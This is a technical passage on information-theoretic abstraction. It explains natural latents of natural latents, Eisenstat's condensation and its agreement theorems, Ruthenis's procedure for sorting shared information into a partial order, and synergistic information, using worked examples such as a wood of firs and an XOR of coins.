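The third deduction gives a condition under which nothing is lost. Write Y₁ for all the bottom variables of the first group together, Λ₁ for that group's natural latent, and Γ for the second-order natural latent. The condition is that each group's latent screens the group off from everything outside it:

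I(Y₁; everything outside the group | Λ₁) = 0, and likewise for every other group

If this holds, Γ is a natural latent over the whole groups Y₁, Y₂ and so on, not only over their latents Λ₁, Λ₂ and so on. Redundancy holds because Y₁ determines Λ₁, and Λ₁ determines Γ. Mediation holds because the latents are independent given Γ and, by the screening condition, the details of each group depend on the rest of the world only through its latent. The whole groups are therefore independent given Γ too.

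For two groups, suppose that redundancy is exact and that screening fails by s₁ and s₂ bits. The mediation error then satisfies

I(Y₁;Y₂|Γ) ≤ I(Λ₁;Λ₂|Γ) + s₁ + s₂

The wood meets the condition exactly, because once the observer knows G and F, all that is still unknown about each fir is its own five bits, which are independent of every other tree.

Without the condition, the result fails, and five independent random bits are enough to show it. Call them a, b, c, d and e, and arrange them in two groups of two variables:

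- group 1: (a, c) and (a, d)
- group 2: (b, c) and (b, e)

For example, suppose two offices have two employees each. Everyone in the first office hears its news, a, and everyone in the second hears b. One employee from each office belongs to a shared chess club and hears the club's news, c. The other two have private news, d and e.

The natural latent of group 1 is a, because both variables contain a, and c and d are independent given a. Likewise, the natural latent of group 2 is b. Since a and b are independent, the natural latent over them is a constant, so the top level of the hierarchy contains no information. But group 1 as a whole contains a, c and d, and group 2 contains b, c and e, so they share c. No level of the hierarchy records this one bit of dependence. Every step was exact and every latent was natural, so checking each group separately would not have revealed the loss.

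One way to recover c, which *You can simply define redunds over collections of subsets* proposes, is to define the higher latent over groups of the original variables instead of over the groups' summaries. ("Redunds" is Wentworth and Lorell's word for redundant latents.) In the two offices, the latent over the whole groups is c. But c is not a function of a and b, so the new top level no longer nests in the level below it.

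The bit c also meets the earlier requirement that a coarser latent contain some information absent from the finer ones. "Tree" does not, because G is already part of "fir". The two definitions give the same latent when the screening condition holds. When it fails, choosing between them means losing either shared information or nesting.

A harder version of the failure comes from Claude Shannon's early work on how pieces of information combine. *Some new insights into information decomposition in complex systems* (2015) describes the lattice he defined, in which one operation joins two variables into a single variable and the other extracts the largest variable that both determine. These operations do not distribute over each other as multiplication does over addition. Let X and Y be independent random bits and let Z record whether they differ. Z shares no information with X or Y alone, but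 the two together determine it. If X and Y belong to one group and Z to another, the groups share a bit that no two individual variables share. Comparing single variables would therefore miss this bit, whereas comparing the two chess players in the offices example would have found c.

How often the screening condition holds in practice is an open question. It seems plausible for species, since what a fir shares with an elm is mostly what trees in general share. It seems much less likely for offices, towns or political parties, whose members usually also belong to other groups.

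### Whether agents who agree at the bottom agree higher up

Suppose Alice and Bob assign the same probabilities to the bottom variables and each builds a stack of exact natural latents on them. If they also group the variables the same way at every level, their latents match at every level, up to relabelling. By the uniqueness theorem, their first-level latents are relabellings of each other. These latents are functions of the bottom variables, so Alice and Bob also assign them the same joint distribution, up to the labels. The theorem therefore applies again at the second level and, by induction, at every level above it.

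*From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* (2026), which studies how language models combine learned skills, uses the same kind of argument to identify a hierarchy of hidden variables. It treats each recovered layer as observed data for the next, provided the recovered layer is a deterministic function of the one below.

Determinism matters more here than it does for a single latent. At the first level, the irrelevant noise that the 2023 definition allowed, such as the rainfall in Honolulu, is harmless. But suppose Alice's latents for firs and acacias both include the same rainfall figure. At the second level, the two latents share that figure, so her concept of a tree must include it. Bob, whose latents omit the rainfall, has a different concept. The 2025 definition avoids this mismatch.

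If Alice and Bob group the variables differently, their intermediate levels can differ completely. Suppose Alice groups the six trees by species. In Bob's town, the trees stand in two gardens, each with one fir, one acacia and one elm, and he groups them by garden. The natural latent of each garden is G, so Bob finds the same 2 bits in both, concludes that there is one level, and never finds F, A or E. His latents violate the screening condition badly, because the gardens share 8 bits and the latents contain only 2 of them.

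Even so, Alice and Bob necessarily have the same top latent. A natural latent is the largest redundant latent over its variables. *Intersection Information Based on Common Randomness* (Griffith, Chong and colleagues, 2013) lists the associative law among the algebraic rules for such common variables, which means that extracting what X and Y have in common, and then what the result has in common with Z, gives the same answer in any order. The top of an exact hierarchy therefore contains precisely what all the bottom variables have in common, however they were grouped.

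The example of the four office workers shows how little this guarantees. There are three ways to divide them into pairs. Pairing by office gives a and b at the first level. Pairing the two chess players, and then the other two, gives c and a constant. The third way gives two constants. The top-level latent is a constant in all three cases, so any two agents agree about it, but no pairing yields all three of the shared bits.

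### How fast the guarantee weakens

Exact results of this kind rarely apply to real data. Karakasis and Saad (2026), in *From Common Information to Canonical Correlation Analysis and Beyond*, note that exactly shared information is zero for most distributions of practical interest. A hierarchy that applies to the physical world therefore has errors at every level.

Approximate agreement does follow from the published theorem, but the guarantee weakens quickly. Let Alice and Bob group alike, with errors of at most ε_med and ε_red at each level, and let δₖ bound how uncertain Bob's latent at level k leaves Alice's. The uniqueness theorem gives δ₁ = ε_med + 2ε_red. At the second level, Alice's latent is natural over her own first-level latents and not over Bob's, which are slightly different variables. Each of Bob's first-level latents determines the corresponding one of Alice's to within δ₁,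 and that in turn determines her second-level latent to within ε_red. Her second-level latent is therefore redundant over Bob's variables with error ε_red + δ₁. Since the theorem counts the redundancy error twice,

δ₂ = ε_med + 2(ε_red + δ₁) = 3δ₁

and in general δₖ = (2ᵏ − 1)δ₁. If both errors are 0.05 bits, then δ₁ is 0.15 bits, which is respectable. By the fourth level the bound is 2.25 bits, more than the whole content of "tree" in the wood.

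The doubling belongs to this proof and need not reflect how far real agents drift apart. The screening condition also removes it. By the first deduction, any single bottom variable determines Alice's top latent to within kε_red. Suppose the latents just below Bob's top level screen off their groups to within s bits. Then Bob's top latent mediates between any two of those whole groups, with an error of at most ε_med + 2s + 2kε_red. Applying the uniqueness theorem once, at the bottom, gives

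H(Alice's top latent | Bob's top latent) ≤ ε_med + 2s + 4kε_red

This bound grows linearly with the number of levels. If every error is 0.05 bits, it is 0.95 bits at the fourth level and 2.15 bits at the tenth, where the doubling argument gives about 153 bits. The bound doesn't require Alice and Bob to use the same groupings. It covers only the top latent, but one can reapply it to any lower part of the hierarchy that both of them treat as a unit.

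Both bounds assume, like the uniqueness theorem, that the agents make identical predictions about the bottom variables. The first also assumes that they use identical groups, and no error term measures how much two groupings differ. If Alice and Bob choose their groups by a threshold, a tiny difference in their estimates could put a variable in different groups, and their latents could then differ by a lot. This dependence on grouping seems a bigger problem than the growth of the errors, since better data can reduce some of the errors but won't determine whether an agent should sort trees by species or by garden.

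### The nearest published theorem

There appears to be no published theorem about natural latents of natural latents, exact or approximate. The closest result is the agreement theorem from condensation, Sam Eisenstat's theory of organising information into latents, each tagged with the given variables it helps to reconstruct. *A summary of condensation* explains the theorem and shows that the uniqueness of natural latents is a special case of it.

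The theorem applies to perfect condensations. In a perfect condensation, any one variable in a latent's tag determines the latent, and the latents depend on each other only in a pattern set by their tags. Given two perfect condensations of the same variables, we can choose any set of those variables and collect, from each condensation, all the latents whose tags contain the whole set. Each collection determines the other.

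In the wood, G's tag is all six trees, and F's tag is the two firs. The collection for the firs is (F, G), which is the natural latent of the firs, and the collection for all six trees is G. So the theorem covers Ruthenis's hierarchy, and Alice and Bob don't have to agree on groups beforehand, because a latent's tag can be any set of variables. The theorem also covers the office workers, where c is a latent whose tag is the two chess players.

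For the approximate case, Eisenstat's follow-up, *Research directions in condensation*, defines a condensation as "almost perfect" if an agent can reconstruct each latent from any sufficiently large part of its tag. Two latents are well separated if their tags differ by enough variables. If both agents' condensations are almost perfect and well separated, their latents should approximately match one to one. Without separation, each of one agent's latents is still determined by a small set of the other's. Eisenstat says theorems like these can be proved, but describes them informally. The worked example has hidden dice of unknown bias, with each observation combining rolls of several dice, and Eisenstat asks for less artificial examples.

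Levels are hard to separate when they are close in scale. In a picture of a tree, one latent might give the tree's position and rough shape, and another the shape of a branch. If the branch is small, an observer can miss it and still know the tree's rough shape. If it makes up a third of the crown, the two latents overlap, and different observers may divide the information between the latents differently.

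A random walk shows what agreement can look like in that case. The given variables are the walker's positions at successive times. Alice divides the period in two at some moment, divides each part again, and continues down to single steps. Her latents are the positions at the dividing moments. Bob does the same but divides the period at different moments. Given the position at a dividing moment, the walk before it and the walk after it are independent, so both sets of latents satisfy the required pattern of independence exactly. None of Alice's latents need correspond to any one of Bob's, but Eisenstat expects that one could estimate each of hers with reasonable confidence from a few of his at about the same level or higher. Alice and Bob could then translate between their hierarchies, even though the levels would differ.

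## Sorting shared information into a partial order of latents

An agent that builds its hierarchy one level at a time has to choose groups before it knows what their members share. It could instead look for shared information in every possible group at once, then work out how the results fit together. *Synthesizing Standalone World-Models, Part 1* (Thane Ruthenis, September 2025) describes a procedure of this kind. Sam Eisenstat's condensation, published the same year, supplies theorems that the procedure lacks.

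### A latent for every subset

Ruthenis begins with a compression problem. Given some variables, find functions of them that are together enough to rebuild every variable and that have the smallest possible total entropy. A solution must store each shared piece of information exactly once. In its first version, the procedure assumes that there is no synergistic information, which several variables carry together but no smaller subset of them carries. It has five steps:

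1. List every non-empty subset of the variables.
2. For each subset, extract all the information that every variable in it contains.
3. Subtract whatever the members of a larger subset around it also share.
4. Delete any latent that has nothing left.
5. Place each remaining latent above those that belong to smaller parts of its own subset.

In the small wood, each tree's 9 bits consisted of G, the bits for its species (F, A or E), and 5 bits of its own.

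| Subset | What every member contains | What is left after subtraction |
|---|---|---|
| All six trees | G (2 bits) | G (2 bits) |
| The two firs | G and F (4 bits) | F (2 bits) |
| One fir and one acacia | G (2 bits) | nothing |
| The first fir alone | everything about it (9 bits) | its own 5 bits |

Six trees have 63 non-empty subsets, and the sorting assigns no information to 53 of them. The other ten correspond to G, the three species latents and the six trees' own bits. These total 38 bits, which is the joint entropy of the wood, so no lossless description could be shorter on average.

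The procedure also works for the four office workers, whose three shared bits could not all be recovered by any one division into pairs. It checks every pair, so it finds the first office's news, the second office's news and the chess club's news, and attaches each to the two people who know it. The two chess players have no private information left over, because office news and club news are all they know.

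The procedure considers every possible group of variables, and the number of groups doubles with each new variable, reaching about 69 billion for 36 variables. Ruthenis accepts that this is intractable as it stands and expects any practical version to use heuristics to decide which groups to try. An agent would then be choosing groups again, though it could try many of them.

Subtraction can also fail. Suppose one camera in a garden can only tell whether a visiting animal is a mammal, while a second can tell whether it is a robin, a cat or a dog, all equally likely. Both cameras show whether the animal is a mammal, which is 0.92 bits of information. The second camera's reading contains 1.58 bits, so subtracting the shared information should leave 0.67 bits. Those bits distinguish cats from dogs, a distinction that applies only when the animal is a mammal. No function of the second camera's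 reading can separate cats from dogs and also be independent of the first camera's reading. Ruthenis assumes that the required functions exist, at least approximately, and this example shows that the assumption excludes some ordinary cases.

Ruthenis calls the surviving latents abstraction factors and describes them as correction terms, which may mean nothing without the information they correct. F gives the concept of a fir only when everything above it is added back, which Ruthenis calls restoring it. The result is (G, F), the natural latent of the two firs.

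### Towers of different heights

In the wood, G is above F, A and E, but none of those three is above another. An ordering that leaves some pairs unranked is called a partial order, and it need not divide into levels. If the wood also contains a boulder that shares no information with the trees, each fir has two latents above its own bits and the boulder has none. On a larger scale, Ruthenis says the tower of abstractions is taller on Earth than on Mars, because Earth has cells, organisms and societies.

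The procedure doesn't match the second level of one tower with the second level of another. A question about "level three" may therefore have no answer for the world as a whole, whereas Oppenheim and Putnam's six levels were meant to apply everywhere. Ruthenis also concludes that an observer can't move up the hierarchy by gradually raising a single error tolerance.

Separate hierarchies can share the same variables. For example, a machine might have two modules, each containing one gear and one pulley. Each component's variable records its design, which it shares with the other component of its kind, and the state of its module, which it shares with the other component in that module. The procedure extracts four latents: the gear design, the pulley design and the states of the two modules. Each latent is shared by a different pair of components, so none is above another. The first gear falls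 under "gear" in a kind hierarchy and under its module in a part-whole hierarchy, and a single run of the procedure produces both hierarchies. The part-whole hierarchy appears only because any one component is enough to reveal the state of its module, which most parts cannot do for their wholes.

Ruthenis also imagines six residents of a city. Three work at the same company and three belong to the same political movement, with one person in both groups and one in neither. The person in both is part of two larger systems that may hardly affect each other.

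An agent can also use the ordering to tell what it can ignore. To model the two firs, it needs their own bits, F and G, but can leave out A and E. Ruthenis calls the latents above a system its abstraction cone. An agent smaller than its world has good reason to want these cones to be small.

The factors are also natural latents, but often only conditionally. The six trees have no natural latent, but once an observer knows F, A and E, the only information the trees still share is G, and any one tree reveals it. G is then a natural latent of all six trees, conditional on the species latents. Ruthenis argues that every factor is a natural latent in this way once the observer knows the other factors above the same variables. Several factors on one path up the ordering, such as F and G, can also form a natural latent together, but F and A cannot because no single tree reveals both.

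Overlapping groups often need such conditions. Suppose two people belong to both the company and the movement, a third only to the company, and a fourth only to the movement. All three employees know the company's news, but two of them also know the movement's news, so the company's news is a natural latent of the three employees only for an observer who already knows the movement's news.

### Condensation and the cost of looking things up

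Eisenstat arrives at a similar ordering by asking how easily an agent can use its stored information. Abram Demski explains the idea in *Condensation* (2025) with an information desk. Each visitor brings one or more questions from a known list, and a clerk answers them from a set of notebooks. Each notebook is tagged with every question it helps to answer, and the clerk must fetch every notebook tagged with any of the visitor's questions. The only aim is to minimize the amount of text the clerk fetches.

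Suppose that questions about fluid mechanics and population dynamics both require differential equations. We could write the equations in both subjects' notebooks or in a separate notebook tagged with both subjects. A visitor with one question reads the same amount either way, but a visitor who asks about both subjects would have to read the copied equations twice. The theory therefore depends on visitors who ask several questions at once.

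In Eisenstat's mathematics, the questions are the given variables and the notebooks are the latents. The contribution relation corresponds to the tags. It specifies which latents contribute to each given variable, and those latents must be enough to rebuild the variable exactly. Demski reports that Eisenstat avoided the word "observable" because dividing observations into variables already imposes a conceptual frame on them. A given variable can also be something the agent has come to believe in without observing it directly. The latents need not be functions of the given variables, so the unknown bias of a coin can be a latent over its flips.

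Let A be the set of variables someone asks about, H(A) their joint entropy, and L(T) the latent with tag T. The conditioned score is

score(A) = Σ H(L(T) | all latents whose tags contain T and more)

with one term for each tag that overlaps A. The clerk always fetches the broader latents along with L(T), so L(T) has to record only what they leave open. In the garden, the choice between cat and dog costs 0.67 bits once the clerk has the notebook on mammals. Eisenstat also defines a simple score, which adds the entropies without conditions. That score charges at least 0.92 bits for the same choice, because the notebook needs an entry even when the animal is a robin.

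The score cannot be lower than H(A), and Eisenstat calls a condensation perfect if the conditioned score equals H(A) for every set A. For one fir and one acacia, the joint entropy is 9 + 9 − 2 = 16 bits. The latents from Ruthenis's procedure achieve this score, with 2 bits each for the latents G, F and A and 5 bits for each tree. Using one notebook per tree scores 18 bits, because both notebooks include G. Using a single notebook for the entire wood scores 38 bits for any question.

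Theorem 5.10 of Eisenstat's paper shows that a perfect score is equivalent to the two conditions in the previous section, on reconstructing latents and on how they depend on each other. Stated exactly, the second is that a latent is independent of all others except those below it, for an observer who knows the latents above it. The conditions play the parts of redundancy and mediation, and a short calculation shows where they come from. Let L_A be all the latents the clerk fetches for A. Since they determine A, H(L_A) = H(A) + H(L_A|A), and the excess cost is therefore

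score(A) − H(A) = H(L_A|A) + [score(A) − H(L_A)]

The term H(L_A|A) is the uncertainty about the notebooks that remains for someone who knows only the answers. The term in brackets measures dependence between latents that the ordering doesn't account for. Neither can be negative, so both are zero in a perfect condensation. When A is a single variable, H(L_A|A) = 0 means the variable determines every latent that contributes to it.

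### What two perfect condensations have in common

Two agents with perfect condensations of the same variables can have different latents. Suppose Alice's latent for the firs is F, while Bob's is F′, which records whether each bit of F differs from the corresponding bit of G. Bob then writes "unlike trees in general" where Alice writes "evergreen". Either fir determines F′, and F′ is independent of G, so Bob's condensation is as good as Alice's. But F′ alone gives no information about F, so Alice also needs G to translate Bob's note.

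This is why Theorem 5.15, the exact agreement theorem from the previous section, concerns a latent together with everything above it. The pairs (F, G) and (F′, G) determine each other, though F and F′ alone do not.

Agreement follows from Wentworth and Lorell's theorem that a mediator determines every redundant latent. Let Alice's collection be all of her latents that contribute to both firs, and define Bob's the same way. Either fir determines Alice's collection, so her collection is redundant. Bob's collection is a mediator, because whatever else he knows about one fir is independent of whatever else he knows about the other. Bob's collection therefore determines Alice's, and by the same argument Alice's determines Bob's. The argument extends to three variables by repeating this step with Bob's collection for the first two as one variable and the third variable as the other.

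Each repetition adds errors when the conditions hold only approximately. Theorem 6.8 covers that case, and *Research directions in condensation* explains how to use it. Suppose Alice wants to translate her G using as few of Bob's latents as possible. She can leave out one of his latents if the trees outside its tag are enough to reconstruct G. Reconstructing G from the firs alone therefore excludes every latent that contributes to no fir, and the same holds for the acacias. If only Bob's version of G contributes to both, the remaining uncertainty about Alice's is at most the sum of three errors: the uncertainty the firs leave about G, the uncertainty the acacias leave about G, and any dependence that Bob's shared latents fail to explain. If each is 0.05 bits, the total is 0.15 bits.

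Overlapping hierarchies make translation less precise. Suppose Bob also has a latent for the soil beside a road where one fir and one acacia grow. This latent contributes to both species, so Alice hasn't yet excluded it. She can exclude it by also using the elms, which adds two more errors and raises the total to 0.25 bits, or accept it as part of her translation.

How much data an agent needs can also depend on where the data come from. In Eisenstat's example, a latent represents the approximate shape of a region, and the given variables are the colours at different points. Many points close together give less information about the shape than the same number of scattered points. The proposed remedy is to replace the count of variables with a relation of "almost containing". For example, the observed points might almost contain a tag if every point in the tag is within a certain distance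 of an observed one. But someone has to choose that relation, and Eisenstat would prefer it to be approximately unique too.

A harder test is the Ising model, a grid of tiny magnets that tend to align with their neighbours. Near a critical temperature, large aligned regions contain smaller islands with the same kinds of shape, and those contain smaller ones, so there is no gap between scales where the latents could be separated. Physicists describe this system with coarse-grained variables, but it is an open question what the agreement theorem implies about two different ways of choosing them.

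### Thirty-six points in four clusters

In a worked example of condensation, the given variables are the positions of 36 points on a plane. The points form four clusters, which fall into two groups, and the clusters within a group are fairly close together. All the clusters have the same shape, which is either round or stretched along one of two diagonals.

One model generates the points in order and predicts each from all the earlier ones. The new information at each step contributes to that point and to every later point. This is optimal for questions about the first point or about all 36, but answering a question about only the last point requires the information from every step. A neural network that generates the whole picture from one list of random numbers is efficient only for questions about the whole picture.

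A hierarchical model has one latent for the shape, one for each group's centre, one for each cluster's centre and one for each point's offset. A question about a few points in one cluster requires the shape, the centres of that cluster and its group, and the offsets of those points. For most questions, this model's score is much closer to the joint entropy than the other models' scores are.

The score is still not perfect, because a point gives only a rough estimate of its cluster's centre. The shape is a bigger problem, since a single point gives almost no information about it. If the three shapes are equally likely, a question about one point uses at least about 1.6 bits too many. Condensation works best when a small part of a latent's tag is enough to estimate the latent accurately.

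The tags also work only if each point always belongs to the same cluster. If the third point moved between two clusters, no fixed tag could describe either cluster correctly. This condition holds for firs, which stay firs, but not for molecules, which organisms replace, or for people, who change jobs. Ruthenis's procedure has the same limitation because it starts from variables over which a hierarchy is already defined. Ruthenis calls obtaining these variables a "deceptively major" problem.

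### Natural latents inside a condensation

Results from March 2026 show how to convert natural latents into condensations and back. The conversion to a condensation tags the natural latent Λ with the full set of variables and adds a separate latent for each variable's remaining details. If the mediation and redundancy errors are each at most ε, the score for any question exceeds the joint entropy by at most 2ε. A natural latent is therefore a condensation with a single level above the variables' own details.

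In the other direction, one condensation contains many natural latents. For any set of given variables, one such natural latent is the collection of latents that contribute to at least two of them. If every score is within ε of the joint entropy, this collection has a mediation error of at most ε and can be reconstructed to within ε bits after any one of the chosen variables is removed. This redundancy condition is weaker than the one in the 2025 definition.

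For all six trees, the collection is G, F, A and E, the 8-bit mediator from the previous section. Any five trees determine it, but no single tree does. For the four office workers, the collection is all three pieces of shared news.

The collection approximately satisfies the 2025 definition if smaller groups within the chosen set share almost nothing beyond what the whole set shares. The two firs meet this requirement, but the six trees do not.

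### When no perfect condensation exists

Many sets of variables have no perfect condensation, and Demski acknowledges that some don't even have an approximate one. The bits X, Y and Z from the previous section, where Z records whether X and Y differ, are an example. Any two of them are independent, so a latent that can be computed from either one alone contains no information. With one notebook per bit, answering a question about all three takes 3 bits, though their joint entropy is only 2 bits. Alice could instead store just X and Y and rebuild Z from them, but then a question about Z alone takes 2 bits rather than 1.

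Agreement also fails, even between two libraries with equally good scores. Alice's copy of X contributes to X and Z. If Bob stores Y and Z and rebuilds X, his copy of Z also contributes to X and Z. The two latents therefore have the same tag, but they are independent of each other.

In the discussion under *Synthesizing Standalone World-Models, Part 1*, one reader suggested ignoring such cases and accepting a more approximate result. The reply was that these cases are a major feature of reality and ignoring them would probably lead nowhere. The reply seems right for a part-whole hierarchy.

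### What the retrieval cost leaves out

The clerk can follow instructions of any length and the library can be any size, but an agent smaller than its world has limited computation and storage. Ignoring the storage limit matters less than one might expect. Answering a question about all the variables requires fetching every notebook, so a perfect condensation takes up no more space than the joint entropy requires. This argument doesn't limit computation, because the notebooks could determine every answer, as with the rules of the Game of Life, and still leave a real agent unable to work it out.

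Demski also considers the rule for fetching notebooks artificial and hard to justify except by its results. If a general notebook could specify which others to fetch, the library that minimized retrieval would contain a separately compressed answer to each question, with no shared concepts. The library that minimized storage would be a single compressed file that a clerk must decode before using any of it. Demski suggests counting both storage and retrieval. Something like shared concepts might appear between these extremes, but Demski does not prove this.

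A reader objected that condensation is a poor model of latent variables if one notebook per question is already the best arrangement. The reply was that the best arrangement typically recovers the latents one would want to write down. The wood example supports this reply, since separate notebooks use 18 bits for a fir and an acacia when 16 are enough.

An embedded agent has no complete distribution over its world, so it may need a version of condensation that works on particular data. *A way to think about Condensation in the algorithmic setting* sketches one that replaces entropy with string length. A main program prints all the observations and can look things up in a list of other strings. To score a set of observations, one deletes as many of these strings as possible while the program still prints that set correctly, then adds up the lengths of the rest.

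For an image of two red squares on a black background, the ideal arrangement includes the main program, a string for "red square" in general and a string for each particular square. Describing one red pixel requires three of these, which is a lot for a single pixel. The description length should be near the minimum for all the pixels in one square, or for the entire image.

The scheme fails on a random sequence in which 70 per cent of the bits are ones. Each bit carries about 0.88 bits of information, but no string can be shorter than 1 bit. The model must either ignore the bias toward ones or combine several bits into one string, which makes questions about single bits harder to answer. In a proposed repair, the main program assigns probabilities to the other strings, and the scheme scores each string by its probability instead of its length.

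### Hierarchies recovered from an assumed model

Statisticians can also show that a hidden hierarchy is unique by assuming that a model of a certain form generated the data, then proving that only one model of that form fits. In a latent tree, for example, the observed variables are the leaves, the hidden variables are the branching points, and each variable depends on the rest only through its neighbours.

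In the earlier example, each species in a country follows a hidden majority, evergreen or deciduous, with probability 0.9. The correlation between the majority and any one species is 0.8. Correlations multiply along a path in this kind of tree, so two species have a correlation of 0.64. Someone with data on three species from many countries can reverse the calculation. If ρ₁₂ is the correlation between species 1 and 2, and so on, the correlation between species 1 and the hidden majority is

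√(ρ₁₂ρ₁₃/ρ₂₃) = √(0.64 × 0.64/0.64) = 0.8

apart from the choice of which value to call evergreen.

With four species, we can also recover the groups from the data. Suppose species 1 and 2 follow one majority, species 3 and 4 follow another, and the two majorities have a correlation of 0.8. Then ρ₁₂ρ₃₄ is about 0.41, while ρ₁₃ρ₂₄ and ρ₁₄ρ₂₃ are both about 0.26. The largest product is the one that pairs the species correctly, even though no species determines the majority it follows.

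The theorem recovers the probabilities in the model but not the hidden values. An observer who knows the entire tree and sees one species in a new country still can't be sure of the majority there. In a perfect condensation, one variable in a latent's tag is enough to determine the latent's value. A tree is also too restrictive for the machine, because the gear would have to be grouped with either the other gears or its module, not both.

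*Nonparametric Identification of Latent Concepts* (Zheng et al., 2025) proves that hidden concepts are identifiable if the classes in the data are diverse enough, without assuming a particular type of concept, functional relation or parametric model. Where the condition fails for the data as a whole, comparisons between particular classes still identify as many concepts as possible. This resembles the observer who can't separate G from F until they see an acacia. The result also recovers which classes involve which concepts, but it doesn't arrange the concepts into a hierarchy.

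Condensation compares two ways of organising the same variables, so it does not require a true model of how the data arose. Demski reports that Eisenstat considers Wentworth's theory too objective and is more interested in what different agents have in common. Even so, where a perfect condensation exists, Eisenstat's theorem fixes the content of each latent and everything above it.

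## Why parts and wholes do not fit the same pattern

Ruthenis's sorting procedure and condensation both look for information that each of several variables contains. This works for kinds such as firs, but not for a whole such as a dog. It is impossible to tell from any single atom that it belongs to a dog, so redundancy fails completely and "dog" is not a natural latent over atoms.

In *Synthesizing Standalone World-Models, Part 1*, Ruthenis explains why the obvious adjustments fail too. An observer doesn't need all the atoms, or any particular group of them, because a head, a paw or a strand of DNA is enough. A rule such as "any large enough sample of atoms" ignores where the atoms come from, and a small region that contains DNA is far more informative than the same number of atoms from all over the body. An observer who hears a bark doesn't need any of the atoms.

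### Information that no single part contains

Several variables have synergistic information about a target if together they reveal something about it that no smaller subset reveals. The standard example is XOR, described earlier, in which X and Y are independent fair coin flips and the bit S records whether they differ.

Ruthenis also defines synergy without a separate target. The synergistic variable of a set is the variable s with the most information about the whole set, subject to

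I(s; A) = 0 for every smaller subset A

For two coins, s is their XOR.

Conditioning on a natural latent removes dependence between the parts, whereas conditioning on a synergistic variable creates it. Once an observer knows that the two coins differ, either coin determines the other. In general, if S is independent of X and of Y separately, the chain rule gives

I(X;Y|S) = I(X;Y) + I(S;X,Y)

Each bit of synergistic information therefore adds one bit of dependence. A synergistic variable over two parts fails mediation by at least its own information content, and it fails redundancy because neither part alone carries any information about it.

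Ruthenis's second example is a 100-by-100 grid in which eight adjacent cells are lit, and the synergistic variable is the shape they form. One cell gives almost no information about the shape. But someone who sees a quarter of the grid will see the whole shape nearly a quarter of the time, so the example doesn't quite satisfy the definition. Real wholes are probably more like this grid than like XOR, in that information about them becomes available from more than one part but fewer than all.

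### A dog in two steps

Ruthenis proposes that "dog" is a natural latent over functions of synergistic variables. The atoms in a DNA string or a skull carry synergistic information, which gives the string its sequence and the skull its shape. Each of these features is enough to identify the animal, and once the animal is known, the features are independent of one another.

A toy animal with three organs of two atoms each shows how this could work. Let D be 1 for a dog and 0 for a cat. In each organ, the first atom is an independent coin flip, and the second matches it in a cat and differs from it in a dog.

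| Variables | What one variable reveals about D | Dependence left once D is known | Natural latent |
|---|---|---|---|
| The six atoms | nothing | 3 bits | none |
| The two atoms of one organ | nothing | 1 bit | a constant |
| The three organs | all of D | none | D |

To find D, Ruthenis adds a stage to the sorting procedure. The procedure now computes a synergistic variable for every subset of the original variables, adds these to the list, and then checks for redundancy as before. Each organ contributes its own copy of D, and the redundancy stage merges the copies.

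The second example is a set of programs that compute the same function using different algorithms and languages. The function is a natural latent over the programs, because knowing it makes them independent. Each program consists of basic operations that must all be in the right places, yet a single operation reveals almost nothing about the function.

The features of a dog can be ambiguous, since a dog's head might belong to a statue or a chimera. Ruthenis concludes that in a world full of odd objects, "dog" is synergistic over the features. It becomes redundant across them once the observer knows that the object is an ordinary animal. Suppose the two coins, X and Y, record whether the head and the DNA, respectively, are a dog's or a cat's, and all four combinations are equally likely. The head and the DNA then share no information, but among ordinary animals they match, so either one reveals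 the other.

Mismatches are rare in the actual world. If one animal in a thousand had the wrong head for its DNA, the two features would share 0.99 bits without any conditioning. Whether "dog" is synergistic or redundant therefore depends partly on which objects the observer considers possible.

### What Ruthenis argues and what is assumed

Ruthenis generalises from these examples to every natural latent. If Λ is a natural latent over some variables, and each of those variables consists of smaller ones, then Λ is supposed to be a function of the synergistic information among the smaller ones.

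Ruthenis argues that forming a concept removes irrelevant parts, so all the remaining parts are necessary. Suppose an observer's variable for each dog also included whatever lay nearby. Some variables would include rocks and others grass, and "dog" would no longer account for everything the variables share. The observer would form two concepts, "dog with rocks" and "dog with grass", or have too many concepts to learn any of them.

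This shows at most that every part is necessary, which is weaker than synergy. In the small wood, determining G requires both of the bits that describe trees in general, but each bit alone gives half of G, so none of the information about G is synergistic. Ruthenis recognises that a latent might combine separate pieces of information in this way, but considers it less plausible for two reasons. Objects seem to be distinct entities, not just sums of parts, and without synergy, learning an object's type would not make its parts informative about each other. Ruthenis acknowledges that both reasons are intuitions.

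A hierarchy also requires the smaller variables to always have a natural latent of their own. Each level would then rest on another, in what Ruthenis calls a "ladder to the bottom". Ruthenis doesn't claim that this holds in general, but finds it hard to think of a counterexample. The six-atom animal seems to be a counterexample, at least for an observer who doesn't yet know D, because the two atoms of an organ are independent and so their only natural latent is a constant. The alternation between synergy and redundancy may also stop on the way up, since it is unclear what synergistic information a random collection of dogs would contain.

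A dog with three legs is still a dog, which is a problem for an argument that every part is necessary. Ruthenis compares this case to Shamir's secret sharing, a cryptographic method that divides a secret among n people so that any k of them can recover it and any k − 1 learn nothing about it. For k = 2, the secret is the height at which a random straight line crosses the vertical axis, and each person receives the line's height at one other position. Any two of these heights determine the line, and therefore the secret, but a single height is compatible with every possible secret.

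Applying the argument about unnecessary parts would leave only k of the shares, chosen arbitrarily. The procedure keeps all of them, because every group of k shares yields a copy of the secret and the redundancy stage merges the copies. Ruthenis calls this solution clunky.

The definition of synergy without a target also does not single out the secret. Suppose the scheme uses arithmetic modulo 5, with shares at positions 1 to 4. Shares 1 and 2 together determine the secret, but neither alone gives any information about it. The same is true of the line's slope, share 3 and share 4. All four variables contain the same amount of information, so the definition gives no reason to choose the secret over the others.

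### Two bits that become three

Ruthenis names two unresolved problems with the procedure. The first is that it counts information twice. Two coins have a joint entropy of 2 bits, but the procedure keeps both coins and adds their XOR, which makes 3 bits. The subtraction step can't remove the extra bit, because neither coin alone contains any information about the XOR.

The excess grows quickly with the number of coins, because every set of independent fair coins has a synergistic variable, which records whether the number of heads is odd. Ten coins therefore give 1,023 one-bit variables but contain only 10 bits of information. In the six-atom animal, D is one of 15 such variables, although the joint entropy is only 4 bits. Even two coins in different cities have a synergistic variable, so the procedure can't distinguish a whole from an arbitrary collection.

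Ruthenis suggests that the extra bits may not be a mistake, because synergistic information might describe the system's probability distribution rather than the particular sample. An observer who has worked out the laws of many systems would next look for what those laws have in common, so the laws would become variables with their own entropy. Ruthenis warns that this reasoning is recent and may be fundamentally confused. The reasoning also doesn't seem to help with the coins. An observer who knows for certain that they are fair and independent has no uncertainty left about the distribution, yet the XOR still varies from one toss to the next.

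### Partial information decomposition

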